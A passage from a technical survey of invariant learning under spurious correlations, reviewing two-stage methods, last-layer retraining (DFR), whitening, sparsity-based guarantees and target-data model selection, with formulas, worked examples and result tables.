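Here λ is the penalty in the random-feature model, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of its activation function. The first term remains when λ = 0, so the model relies on spurious features even without an explicit penalty. This term doesn't depend on p, so once the model is wide enough, making it wider makes no difference. With 800 inputs and 2,000 samples, the penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the model clearly relied on the spurious features. For a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared.

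Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) come closest to a counterexample in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They observe that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the inputs vary a lot, because it can use them with small weights. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction the data span.

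Holstege and colleagues apply whitening to a version of Sagawa and colleagues' model in which the spurious feature is scaled up. They prove that the max-margin classifier then relies mostly on the core feature, even when noise features outnumber examples and the classifier fits every example. If the spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time and both features have a noise level of 0.1, the limiting weights are 0.97 on the core feature and, after adjusting for scale, 0.02 on the spurious one.

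Holstege and colleagues differ from Wald and colleagues mainly in assuming stronger signals and fewer dimensions relative to the number of examples. They keep the signals and the total noise at a fixed size as the number of examples grows, and the dimension grows only in proportion, so the data contain enough information to separate the two features. Under Wald and colleagues' conditions, the signals are much weaker, and the inputs already vary by similar amounts in all the directions that the data span, so whitening would change little. The resulting classifier would still have a margin above γ, and the impossibility theorem would apply to it.

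## Can a second stage on held-out data restore invariance?

Wald and colleagues restore invariance in the problems covered by their impossibility theorem, using a two-stage method. The first stage ignores invariance and may fit its training data perfectly. The second stage enforces invariance on examples not used in the first, and has only two parameters. Retraining the last layer of a neural network is a similar approach that has greatly raised worst-group accuracy, although it has much less theoretical support.

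### One classifier per environment, then two weights

The method uses the Gaussian model with two environments:

1. Split the examples from each environment into two halves at random.
2. Average y·x over the first half of each environment. The two averages, w₁ and w₂, are the first-stage classifiers.
3. Give each input the score (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x, whose sign is the prediction. Use the held-out halves to choose v₁ and v₂, with the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| equal to 1. The average score of the positive examples must be the same in both environments. If several choices meet this condition, take the one with the highest total of y times the score.

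The condition on average scores is a version of equal opportunity, a fairness criterion. For loan applications, it would mean that qualified applicants from both groups get the same score on average.

With unlimited data, w_e equals μ_c + θ_eμ_s, so the combined classifier is

w = (v₁ + v₂)μ_c + (v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)μ_s.

Its average score on positive examples in environment e is w·μ_c + θ_e(w·μ_s). If θ₁ and θ₂ differ, the two averages agree only when w·μ_s = 0, which requires

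v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0.

For θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the possible weights are (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The first pair has the higher total score and gives

w = −0.5(μ_c + μ_s) + (μ_c + 0.5μ_s) = 0.5μ_c.

The spurious signal cancels, and half of the core signal remains. Losing the other half causes more errors because the noise in w₁ and w₂ doesn't cancel. Without noise, the loss wouldn't matter, because only the direction of w affects predictions.

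The same constraint would be useless if the learner imposed it on all d weights using the training data, because when d exceeds N, a linear classifier can make the two averages equal by memorising examples, however large w·μ_s is. In the second stage, the noise in the held-out examples is independent of w₁ and w₂, so the average scores measure how much each classifier relies on the background. The constraint also fixes v₁ and v₂ up to sign, so the learner cannot use them to memorise examples.

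The resulting classifier can get many of its own training examples wrong. Suppose there are 2,000 examples per environment, d = 10,000, σ = 1, |μ_c| = 3 and |μ_s| = 6. Each example in the first half of environment 1 contributes its own noise to w₁, which moves the example's score under w₁ toward its label by about 10. Because the classifier gives w₁ a weight of −0.5, this noise moves the final score away from the label by about 5, while the core signal moves it back by only 4.5. The classifier therefore gets about 55% of these examples wrong, compared with about 12% of new ones.

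### What the guarantee requires

Sampling error affects both stages. Suppose each environment has M held-out positive examples. The constraint then typically leaves a w·μ_s of about σ|w|√(2/M)/|θ₁ − θ₂|. Substituting this into the error formula gives a robust error of about

Q( (w·μ_c)/(σ|w|) − √(2/M)/|θ₁ − θ₂| ).

The dimension d affects the first term through the noise in w₁ and w₂. The second term doesn't depend on d because the second stage fits only two numbers. This approximation is a simple illustration and isn't part of the proof by Wald and colleagues.

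The next table applies it to the example above, with θ₁ = 1 and M = 500. The third column assumes that the second stage satisfies w·μ_s = 0 exactly.

| θ₂ | Weights | Error with exact invariance | Typical robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1) | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 12% | 15% |
| 0.9 | (−0.9, 1) | 42% | 66% |

With θ₂ = 0.5, averaging y·x over all 4,000 examples would give a classifier that is wrong more than 99% of the time at θ = −1. The two-stage method does far better, but it fails when the environments are nearly alike. With θ₂ = 0.9, only a tenth of the core signal remains, and there are too few held-out examples to cancel the spurious signal accurately.

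The formal guarantee (Proposition 2) assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ differ by more than 0.1. Let N_min be the size of the smaller environment's sample, and let r_c and r_s again be the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. Apart from factors that depend on the failure probability, the conditions on the signals are

r_s² ≥ C_s · σ²√d/N_min,

r_c² ≥ C_c · σ² · max{ Q⁻¹(ε)·√(d/N_min), √d/N_min, r_s²/(N_min·r_c²) }.

Here C_s and C_c are constants, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε (1.64 for ε = 5%). If these conditions hold and N_min is not too small, the robust error is at most ε with high probability. The data needn't be split evenly between the stages, and Wald and colleagues expect that giving more to the first would work better.

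The first term in the maximum comes from the noise in the first-stage averages. If the signals and σ stay fixed, N_min has to grow in proportion to d. The impossibility theorem uses σ² = 1/d, so the first term shrinks as d grows, and the two-stage method can succeed in that setting.

The spurious signal has to be strong enough to measure. Otherwise, the constraint mostly reflects noise, and the resulting weights could be close to (−1, 1), which would cancel the core signal.

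The appendix states the conditions in terms of the gap Δ = |θ₁ − θ₂|. The main condition on r_c² contains a factor of 1/Δ, so if the gap halves, meeting it with the same signal takes four times as much data. One condition on r_s² grows like 1/Δ⁴ when the gap is small, so meeting it after the same halving takes 16 times as much data.

The proposition also needs a condition missing from its statement. No classifier can have a robust error below Q(r_c/σ), but if d is fixed and N_min grows, the printed conditions allow r_c to shrink towards zero. The proposition would then guarantee a small error in a problem where even the best classifier is close to guessing. The proof bounds |w| by the noise in the first-stage averages, which works only if the norm of the core signal is no larger than that of the noise. Requiring r_c/σ to be large enough compared with Q⁻¹(ε) fixes this. The problems in the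 impossibility theorem already meet that requirement, so the theorem's claim that invariance is attainable still holds.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Wald and colleagues also tried the method on Waterbirds. They used a pretrained network to turn each image into 512 features, multiplied these by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. They then trained logistic regression models on the resulting d random features, with d between 50 and 2,500. They treated the background as the environment and measured each model's false-negative rate, the share of waterbirds it classifies as landbirds, on each background. They tested whether a penalty could reduce the gap between the two rates, averaging over 25 runs.

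For a single logistic regression, the penalty reduced the gap only until d reached about 1,000, when the model could fit the training set perfectly. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by only 20% on average, regardless of d.

The experiment differs from the theorem in several ways. The first stage trained logistic regressions instead of averaging y·x, and the second stage used a penalty instead of an exact constraint. Wald and colleagues also reused the whole training set in both stages because so few images were available for estimating the gap. The labels are far from balanced within each environment. Waterbirds make up about 85% of the training images with water backgrounds but less than 2% of those with land backgrounds. So the result supports the idea of enforcing invariance on only two numbers, but it doesn't test the benefit of held-out data.

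### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a two-stage method for neural networks called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It trains a network by ERM, then replaces the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on held-out data containing equal numbers from each group. A group is a combination of label and spurious attribute. The spurious attribute doesn't predict the label in such balanced data, so the new layer is unlikely to rely on it. DFR therefore needs no invariance constraint, but it does need group labels for the held-out data.

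The next table gives worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the label is toxicity and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic group.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

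DFR roughly matches GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. DFR also lowers average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

These results suggest that ERM had already learned the core features but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with a plain grey background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so some of the features it used to recognise birds may have come from there. In experiments with smaller networks and no pretraining, the core features were still usually recoverable. The exception was a dataset in which an easy digit predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was a photograph of a car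 or truck.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't show directly whether the new layer ignores the spurious features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises this doubt after applying DFR to skin images in which coloured patches were associated with benign lesions. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant lesions without a patch but fell significantly on benign lesions without one.

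### Is it enough to hold data out?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that fitting the last layer to held-out data worked much better than fitting it to reused training data. Later studies reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training set. These gains suggested that holding data out might help by itself.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the ERM models' training set. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Without any balancing, it was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets in the table above.

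In the Gaussian model, if the held-out data have the same spurious correlation as the training data, the most accurate last layer still uses the background. Holding data out stops memorised examples from hiding this reliance, but the second stage also needs a way to discourage it. Wald and colleagues use environment labels and a constraint, while DFR uses balanced groups. Some other methods balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that are difficult for the first network.

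Hill and colleagues had originally expected a different explanation, that training might collapse the features of each class towards a single point and that retraining on uncollapsed features would then lead to a better max-margin classifier. They found no strong evidence of this collapse during normal training, and the retrained last layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Results about max-margin classifiers may therefore have little relevance to last layers retrained this way.

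### How much data does the second stage need?

The second stage of DFR fits one weight per feature, and a typical image network has about 2,000 features, so this stage can overfit too. Kirichenko and colleagues dealt with this by penalising the absolute size of the weights and averaging ten models, each fitted to a different balanced subset.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a second stage in which the number of features d is smaller than the number of retraining examples n but of similar size. Their data come from two Gaussian classes, and the rarer class makes up a share π of the examples. The usual correction gives each rare example a weight of (1 − π)/π. They prove that, under squared loss, the two classes have equal error in the limit of large d and n if the weight is instead

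(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · (d/n)/(2π − d/n).

With π = 0.2 and d/n = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. If the classes have means ±μ with |μ| = 2 and noise of variance 1, the corrected weight gives both classes an error of 5.5%. Discarding examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size gives an error of 9.1%, because it leaves only 40% of the data.

The formula requires d/n to be less than 2π, so the rarer class must have more than d/2 examples. Otherwise, no finite weight equalises the two errors. With 2,048 features, this would take more than 1,024 rare examples, whereas the whole Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. The requirement may be milder in practice, since many features are redundant and Stromberg and colleagues use a smaller effective dimension for real images. On CelebA, they found that the best weight did increase as the retraining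 set got smaller. Their formulas cover class imbalance, so they don't guarantee invariance between environments.

Hill and colleagues found that on CelebA, DFR worked better when they discarded majority examples than when they gave minority examples more weight. This may not contradict the theory's prediction that weighting works better, because they used the conventional weights, which are too small under the theory unless n is much larger than d.

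Whitening can reduce reliance on spurious features without group labels, and Holstege and colleagues report that it can also improve DFR. But when the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions have a very small estimated variance, so rescaling magnifies their noise. In Holstege and colleagues' theorem, the squared length of the noise weights is proportional to ψ/(ψ − 1), where ψ > 1 is the ratio of noise features to examples. This factor is 2 for ψ = 2 but 11 for ψ = 1.1. They reduce the problem in practice by correcting the estimated variances before rescaling.

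### When the first stage misses the core feature

A second stage can't use a feature that the first stage never learned. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) study this problem using a two-layer network whose inputs contain one core feature, one spurious feature and noise. They prove that ERM learns both features, but learns the spurious one faster if it agrees with the label more often than the core one does. IRMv1 with a heavy penalty learns neither feature when training starts from random weights.

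They also analyse what happens when training switches from ERM to IRMv1. If ERM has learned both the core and the spurious feature well, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. If ERM has barely learned the core feature, the next step weakens it further. Both results cover a single training step in a network with a linear activation, so they don't show what the network has learned by the end of training.

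Their remedy, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), is designed to make the first stage learn more features. After each round, it separates the correctly classified training examples from the misclassified ones. In the next round, it trains a new last layer and updates the features to reduce the highest loss among the groups of misclassified examples. An extra term in the loss preserves performance on the examples that earlier rounds classified correctly. If ERM has learned mainly colour, the misclassified examples are those in which colour is misleading, so the network has to learn other features in the next round.

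The evidence for FeAT itself is experimental. On the original Colored MNIST task, where a classifier that ignores colour can reach 75% accuracy, IRMv1 reached 59.8% with fixed features from ERM and 70.6% with fixed features from FeAT. Part of this gap arose because fixing the ERM features lowered accuracy, since IRMv1 reached 67.3% when it could keep adjusting them. On the version with 10% label noise, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.3%.

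Test accuracy on the original task depended heavily on the number of rounds. It was 11% after one round, 71% after two and 10% after three. Chen, Huang and colleagues could detect the third-round drop without test data, because accuracy on the examples that FeAT was supposed to preserve fell from 88% to 44%.

The gains were smaller on more realistic data. On CivilComments, FeAT raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 70.3% with IRMv1 as the second stage, but with DFR, accuracy was 77.3% for both sets of features. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, FeAT raised DFR's worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 43.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

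## Can the optimiser or a sparsity constraint produce invariance instead?

In some simple models, either can produce invariance. Gradient descent can avoid learning an unstable signal, even without an invariance penalty, if each step uses data from only one environment. A limit on the number of features can stop a model from satisfying the penalty by memorising. But the proofs cover small or highly structured classes of predictors, and none shows that a network able to fit any set of labels will learn invariant features.

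### Large steps on one environment at a time

Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study matrix sensing, a kind of regression in which each input X is a d×d matrix of random numbers. The label in environment e is

Y = ⟨X, A⟩ + ⟨X, B_e⟩,

where ⟨X, A⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. A is the same in every environment, while B_e varies. Both have low rank, so each carries signal in only a few directions. The learner predicts ⟨X, UUᵀ⟩ and trains the d×d matrix U by gradient descent on squared error, starting close to zero.

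Standard training mixes the environments in every batch, so it learns A plus the average of the B_e if that average isn't zero. Xu and colleagues instead pick one environment at random for each step and draw the whole batch from it.

A scalar example shows why this can help. Suppose A has strength 1 in one direction. In another direction, B_e has strength −9 in half the environments and 11 in the other half, so its average is also 1. While U is small, a step of size η multiplies its component in each direction by about 1 + η times the current strength. With η = 0.05, the component for A grows by a factor of 1.05 at every step. The component for B_e is multiplied by 0.55 or 1.55, depending on the environment, so one step of each kind multiplies it by about 0.85. After 100 steps, 50 of each kind, the shared component is about 130 times larger and the varying one is nearly 3,000 times smaller.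 Mixed batches would have multiplied both components by 1.05 at every step.

In this example, the varying component shrinks only when the step size η is above about 0.02. With η = 0.01, the two factors are 0.91 and 1.11, and their product is slightly above 1, so the varying component grows too.

The theorem assumes that A has strength 1 in each of its directions. Let M₁ be an upper bound on the size of the spurious strengths, and let M₂ be a lower bound on their variance divided by one plus the size of their mean. The step size η must lie between 24/M₂ and 1/(64M₁). The spurious signal must also vary along nearly fixed directions that are almost perpendicular to those of A. Each step needs about d samples times a polynomial in the ranks and log d, far fewer than the d² parameters in U. Under these conditions, UUᵀ is close to A with probability above 99% after a number of steps of order log(d)/η.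 If the ranks and signal strengths stay fixed, the error is of order log d · √(d/m), where m is the number of samples per step.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with mixed batches, U learns both signals in a case where the spurious strengths average 1. U never comes close to A during training, so stopping early wouldn't help.

The heterogeneity condition is extreme, because the allowed range of step sizes is empty unless M₂ is more than 1,536 times M₁. Since a variance can't exceed M₁², the spurious signal must sometimes be over 1,500 times as strong as A. In the scalar example, the strengths would have to swing by more than 3,000 around their mean instead of 10. But in simulations with d = 100, 8,000 samples per step and η = 0.05, the spurious signal disappeared once the swing exceeded about 5.

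The result extends to two-layer networks that square the output of each hidden neuron, provided that the stable and varying features are separate random directions. U has more parameters than a batch has samples, but the solution doesn't fit ⟨X, B_e⟩ in any environment. The result therefore doesn't cover interpolating networks, and it is compatible with the impossibility theorem for interpolating classifiers.

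### A low training loss weakens the penalty

An exact fit to the training labels makes the IRMv1 penalty zero under squared loss, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that a close fit makes it small. If the training risks sum to at most ρ, the squared gradient in every environment is at most 2Lρ, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes with the multiplier. If the gradient were larger, adjusting the multiplier could push the risk below zero, which is impossible. For L = 2 and ρ = 0.01, no squared gradient can exceed 0.04, whichever features the model uses. The problem is worse when environments are few or similar, because a spurious feature can then give a low risk in all of them.

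The paper's remedy is to extrapolate the penalty. It first squares the gradient on each example, then averages the squares within each environment e to get J_e. The value for a mixture of environments is the average of their J_e, weighted by each environment's share, so the method can extrapolate by giving some environments negative weight. If J_e is 2 in one environment and 3 in the other, weights of −1 and 2 give a penalty of 4. One version, mm-IRMv1, uses the worst combination within a set limit, and the other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the J_e to their sum.

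The paper gives no guarantee for this remedy, and squaring first causes a problem when labels are noisy, because J_e is then nonzero even for an invariant predictor. In the regression example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, J_e is 400 and 1,600 for X₁, but only about 76 and 151 for the pooled fit on X₂. Extrapolating with weights of −1 and 2 gives 2,800 for X₁ and about 226 for the X₂ fit, so the new penalty would push training towards the spurious feature.

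mm-IRMv1 worked better in the paper's own simulations, where the label noise has the same variance in every environment. The simulations had five causes and five effects of the label, and two environments with noise scales of 0.2 and 1. The mean squared error of the causal weights was 0.80 with IRMv1 and 0.22 with mm-IRMv1. With scales of 0.2 and 0.6, which are harder to tell apart, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01.

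On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, IRMv1 reached 64.7% accuracy, v-IRMv1 68.1% and mm-IRMv1 66.8%. But these models were selected using data from the test environment. IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero in the last 50 epochs, as the diagnosis predicts. On PACS, with photographs, cartoons and sketches for training and paintings for testing, v-IRMv1 reached 75.9% and ERM 76.7%.

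The bound on the penalty applies to interpolating networks. The remedy doesn't work for them because, under squared loss, an exact fit also makes every J_e zero.

### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

The shape of a penalty also affects whether it can remove a spurious feature completely. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this using Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes changes such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated.

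Their basic model has one feature with a predictive weight β = wθ, where w and θ are weights in successive layers. When both are small, the feature reduces the training loss by an amount proportional to wθ, which is quadratic in the weights. A quadratic penalty can outweigh this reduction and hold β at exactly zero. A quartic penalty can't, because near zero it is much smaller than the reduction.

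Let the feature have variance 1 and covariance a > 0 with the label, and let γ measure how much it varies between environments. Write μ for the strength of weight decay, an ordinary penalty on squared weights, and λ₂ and λ₄ for the strengths of the quadratic and quartic invariance penalties. Training then settles at

β = max{0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))} / (1 + λ₄γ).

The table uses μ = 0.1, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 1, and a more stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

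| Penalty | Weight on shortcut | Weight on stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 7 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic, λ₂ = 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Quartic, λ₄ = 10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The quadratic penalty removes only the shortcut when λ₂ is between 6.3 and 24. This leads to the testable prediction that matching feature means should remove a shortcut at a finite penalty strength, while matching only covariances, or penalising differences in risk as VREx does, should shrink it gradually. IRM's penalty is mainly quartic, but its higher-order terms have mixed signs, so its effect may not increase steadily with λ.

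Wang, He and Cui found these patterns in small models of the form β = wθ, where the measured thresholds closely matched the predicted ones. The same patterns appeared in ReLU networks, though at different penalty strengths. The penalties began to damage the stable features at lower strengths with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192, because sampling noise makes stable features look variable.

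The theory describes where training settles under weight decay and doesn't cover an interpolating network. Reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortcut's threshold from 6.3 to 64, because a smaller μ makes it easier for the network to shrink w and enlarge θ, which lowers the penalty without changing the prediction. The formula also assumes that γ is known, but Wang, He and Cui acknowledge that a finite set of environments can't identify it without further assumptions.

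### Limiting the number of features

Another approach, used by Sparse IRM, is to limit how many features the final layer can use so that the model can't fit every label. Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, start from a penalty that compares the risk under one shared set of weights with the lowest risk attainable in each environment using the same features. A linear model with more features than training examples can make this penalty zero too, so it no longer favours the core features.

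Their data model has a label that is a linear function of d_c core features plus noise. Each spurious feature is a scaled copy of the label plus noise whose strength differs between environments, and the remaining features are pure noise. They prove that if each environment supplies at least on the order of

poly(d_c) · log(E·d/δ)

samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the core features have a lower penalised loss than any other set of at most d_c features. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log d. The constants get worse as the environments become more alike. An earlier analysis of sparse IRM by Zhou and colleagues (2022) had confused empirical and population quantities, which Du and Banerjee correct.

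This theorem assumes a search through all the feature sets, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. Du and Banerjee therefore also analyse iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step, keeps the s largest weights and sets the rest to zero. Their bound on the distance to the invariant predictor has one term of order √(d_c · log d / n) and another that doesn't contain n, so as printed it doesn't guarantee that the error goes to zero with more data.

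The second term comes from a problem with this theorem's objective, which penalises the derivative of the risk with respect to every weight, including those set to zero. EILLS penalises only the derivatives for selected inputs. At the invariant predictor, the derivative for an input that is an effect of the label isn't zero, because that input contains the label's noise.

The penalised objective can favour a feature that isn't invariant, as in this small example. Let X₁ and the label noise each have variance ½, let Y be their sum, and let X₂ equal Y plus noise with standard deviation 1 in one environment and ½ in the other. If the model may use only one feature, the invariant predictor X₁ has a total risk of 1 and a penalty of 2, while the predictor 0.65·X₂ has a total risk of 0.77 and a penalty of 0.75. No multiple of X₁ gets below 1 on either measure, so the best one-feature model uses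 X₂, an effect of Y, at every penalty strength. The theorem still holds, because its second term allows for this kind of error, but it doesn't establish that the fast method finds the core features.

The experiments were more encouraging. Each MNISTCIFAR image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and the photograph is the core feature. ProbMask is an earlier method that prunes weights throughout the network. The table gives test accuracy.

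| Method | MNISTCIFAR | Ten-digit Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 28.3% |
| ERM with thresholding | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| IRMv1 | 52.9% | 58.9% |
| IRMv1 with ProbMask | 57.3% | 65.2% |
| IRMv1 with thresholding | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| Core features only | 77.9% | 71.4% |

Thresholding barely helped ERM, so sparsity helped only when combined with the penalty. On MNISTCIFAR, thresholding added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for ProbMask. But it set only 12% of the final layer's weights to zero, while the theorem concerns a small set of core features among many others.

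Sparse IRM's guarantees don't apply to interpolating networks, since the sparsity limit is meant to prevent interpolation. The thresholded network reached 80.8% training accuracy on Colored MNIST, so it didn't interpolate either.

### A guarantee from a single environment

Sparsity can also give a guarantee without a set of environments to compare. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that the true label is a function f of at most k out of d features, with no noise. Let V be the VC dimension of the predictors allowed on any k features. The number of training examples must be at least

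C · ((V + k log d)/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-feature predictor h that fits all the training labels has error at most ε in any new environment where the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way. With a million features and k = 5, the term k log d is only about 69.

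The proof starts from ordinary learning theory, which bounds the probability that h and f disagree on an input drawn from the training distribution. Whether they disagree depends only on the features they use, so if the distribution of those features stays the same, the probability of disagreement does too, and the bound still holds.

The condition has to include the features used by h. Suppose the label equals X₁, and X₂ is 0 in every training example. A predictor that outputs X₁ when X₂ = 0 and the opposite when X₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever X₂ = 1. A limit of k = 1 excludes this predictor, but k = 2 allows it, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for it in the new environment.

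The theorem covers interpolation, because it applies to predictors with zero training error. But it gives no useful guarantee for a large network that can fit any labelling, since V would then be at least as large as the number of examples. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for predictors that depend on k directions in the input space instead of k individual features. This version fits neural networks better, but the required sample size grows linearly with d.

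When labels are noisy, sparsity can't separate a core feature from an equally simple shortcut. In a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and the colour disagrees 15% of the time in training but 90% in the test environment. The best one-feature predictor on the training data uses colour. The paper's bound for noisy labels is

(opt + λ)/r + ε.

Here opt, the lowest training error in the class, is 0.15, and λ, the lowest sum of training and test error for a single predictor, is 0.5. The overlap r is 0.46, because mismatched digits and colours are 0.46 times as common in training as in the test. The bound is therefore above 1.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

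Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained logistic regression on Californians and tested it on Texans, using a lasso penalty to vary how many of 711 columns the model used. Balanced accuracy in Texas, which weights the two income classes equally, peaked at 86.8% with about 101 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. On held-out Californians, it was about 87.5% in both cases. Most of the drop in Texas came after about 604 columns, where accuracy was still 85.4%, so the number of columns doesn't explain all of it. A weaker lasso penalty also allows larger weights, which may explain some of the later drop.

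## When do a few labelled target examples make invariance useful?

A hospital that plans to use a model can often label a few of its own cases first. It then needs low risk only on its own patients, not at every hospital in a family F, and the labelled cases are evidence about which predictor achieves that.

Kostin and colleagues study this problem for linear regression. The learner has n_P labelled examples from the source environments, n_Q from the target (usually far fewer), and a list of K subsets of the inputs. Regressing the label on each subset in the source data gives K candidate predictors. The aim is a low excess risk, which is a predictor's risk on the target minus the risk of the best linear predictor for that target.

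In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ cause Y, which equals X₁ + X₂ plus noise. X₃ and X₄ are effects of Y, each equal to Y plus noise. X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the target, the means of X₁ and X₂ each rise by t, and X₃ equals Y + t plus noise.

| Inputs used | Target risk | t = 0.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² | 2.25 | 11 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
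| All four | 0.33 + t²/9 | 0.36 | 1.33 |

Both {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} are invariant, but using all four inputs is better than using either subset when t is below about 1.22. Source data contain no information about t, so knowing exactly which subsets are invariant isn't enough to decide which predictor to use, though a few target labels might make that possible.

### Where the candidates come from

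Suppose the learner knows which variables cause which, and which of them behave differently in the target. If there are no hidden confounders, the largest invariant subset leaves out only the direct effects of Y that change, along with everything downstream of them. In the example, this removes X₃. A learner who wasn't sure whether X₄ also changes would list {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}, plus the full set of inputs in case the shift is small. With hidden confounders, the list can contain as many as 2^(d/4) subsets, even if the learner has full causal knowledge.

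The learner can also build a list of candidate subsets by testing for invariance across the source environments. If two source environments differ only in the mean of X₁, all eight subsets that contain X₁ look invariant. Invariant Causal Prediction would return their intersection, X₁ alone, which has the highest target risk in the table. Kostin and colleagues keep all eight as candidates because they include the two that are also invariant in the target.

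### The procedure

1. Split the labelled target examples in half and fit an ordinary regression to the first half.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this regression's. The allowed mean squared difference is of order d/n_Q. If no candidate remains, return the target regression.
3. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average.
4. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the average's by more than the order of log K/n_Q, where K now counts only the remaining candidates.
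5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round discards nothing, then return the average. If a round discards everything, return the candidate closest to the average.

Step 2 guards against negative transfer, where using source data gives a worse result than using target data alone. The target regression has an excess risk of order d/n_Q, so a candidate whose distance from it is much larger than d/n_Q must predict the target poorly.

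### Why not pick the candidate with the lowest target error?

The obvious alternative is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples. Its general guarantee is an excess risk within √(log K/n_Q) of the best candidate's, whereas good averaging methods get within log K/n_Q.

A calculation with two candidates shows where the difference comes from. Let R₁ and R₂ be their target risks and D the mean squared difference between their predictions. If labels and predictions are bounded, the measured difference in risk has an error of about c√(D/n_Q) for some constant c. Picking the wrong candidate can therefore cost about that much. But the average of the two predictors has risk

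(R₁ + R₂)/2 − D/4.

If the data can't separate the candidates, R₁ and R₂ differ by at most about c√(D/n_Q). The average of their predictions is then worse than the better candidate by at most (c/2)√(D/n_Q) − D/4, which is at most c²/(4n_Q). When the predictions are far apart, the D/4 gain from averaging is large enough to offset the uncertainty about which candidate is better.

This advantage mostly disappears when one candidate is nearly perfect. In that case D is about equal to the gap in risk, so the measurement error shrinks with the gap. Picking the candidate with the lowest error can then also detect gaps of order log K/n_Q. The main guarantee from Kostin and colleagues is strongest in this case, because it requires the best candidate's excess risk to be small compared with the gaps. So the slow rate they quote for simple selection is too pessimistic there. Their procedure keeps one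 clear theoretical advantage, since step 2 can make K much smaller before the finer comparison begins.

### How large do the gaps have to be?

Write ε* for the excess risk of the best candidate. With high probability, the procedure's excess risk is at most the smaller of

C·d/n_Q and ε* + Δ_max + 3r(n_P).

Here r(n_P) is the error from having limited source data. The gap between the best candidate and another is too small to detect if it is below a threshold of order ε* + log K/n_Q + r(n_P). Δ_max is the largest such gap, or zero if every gap is above the threshold.

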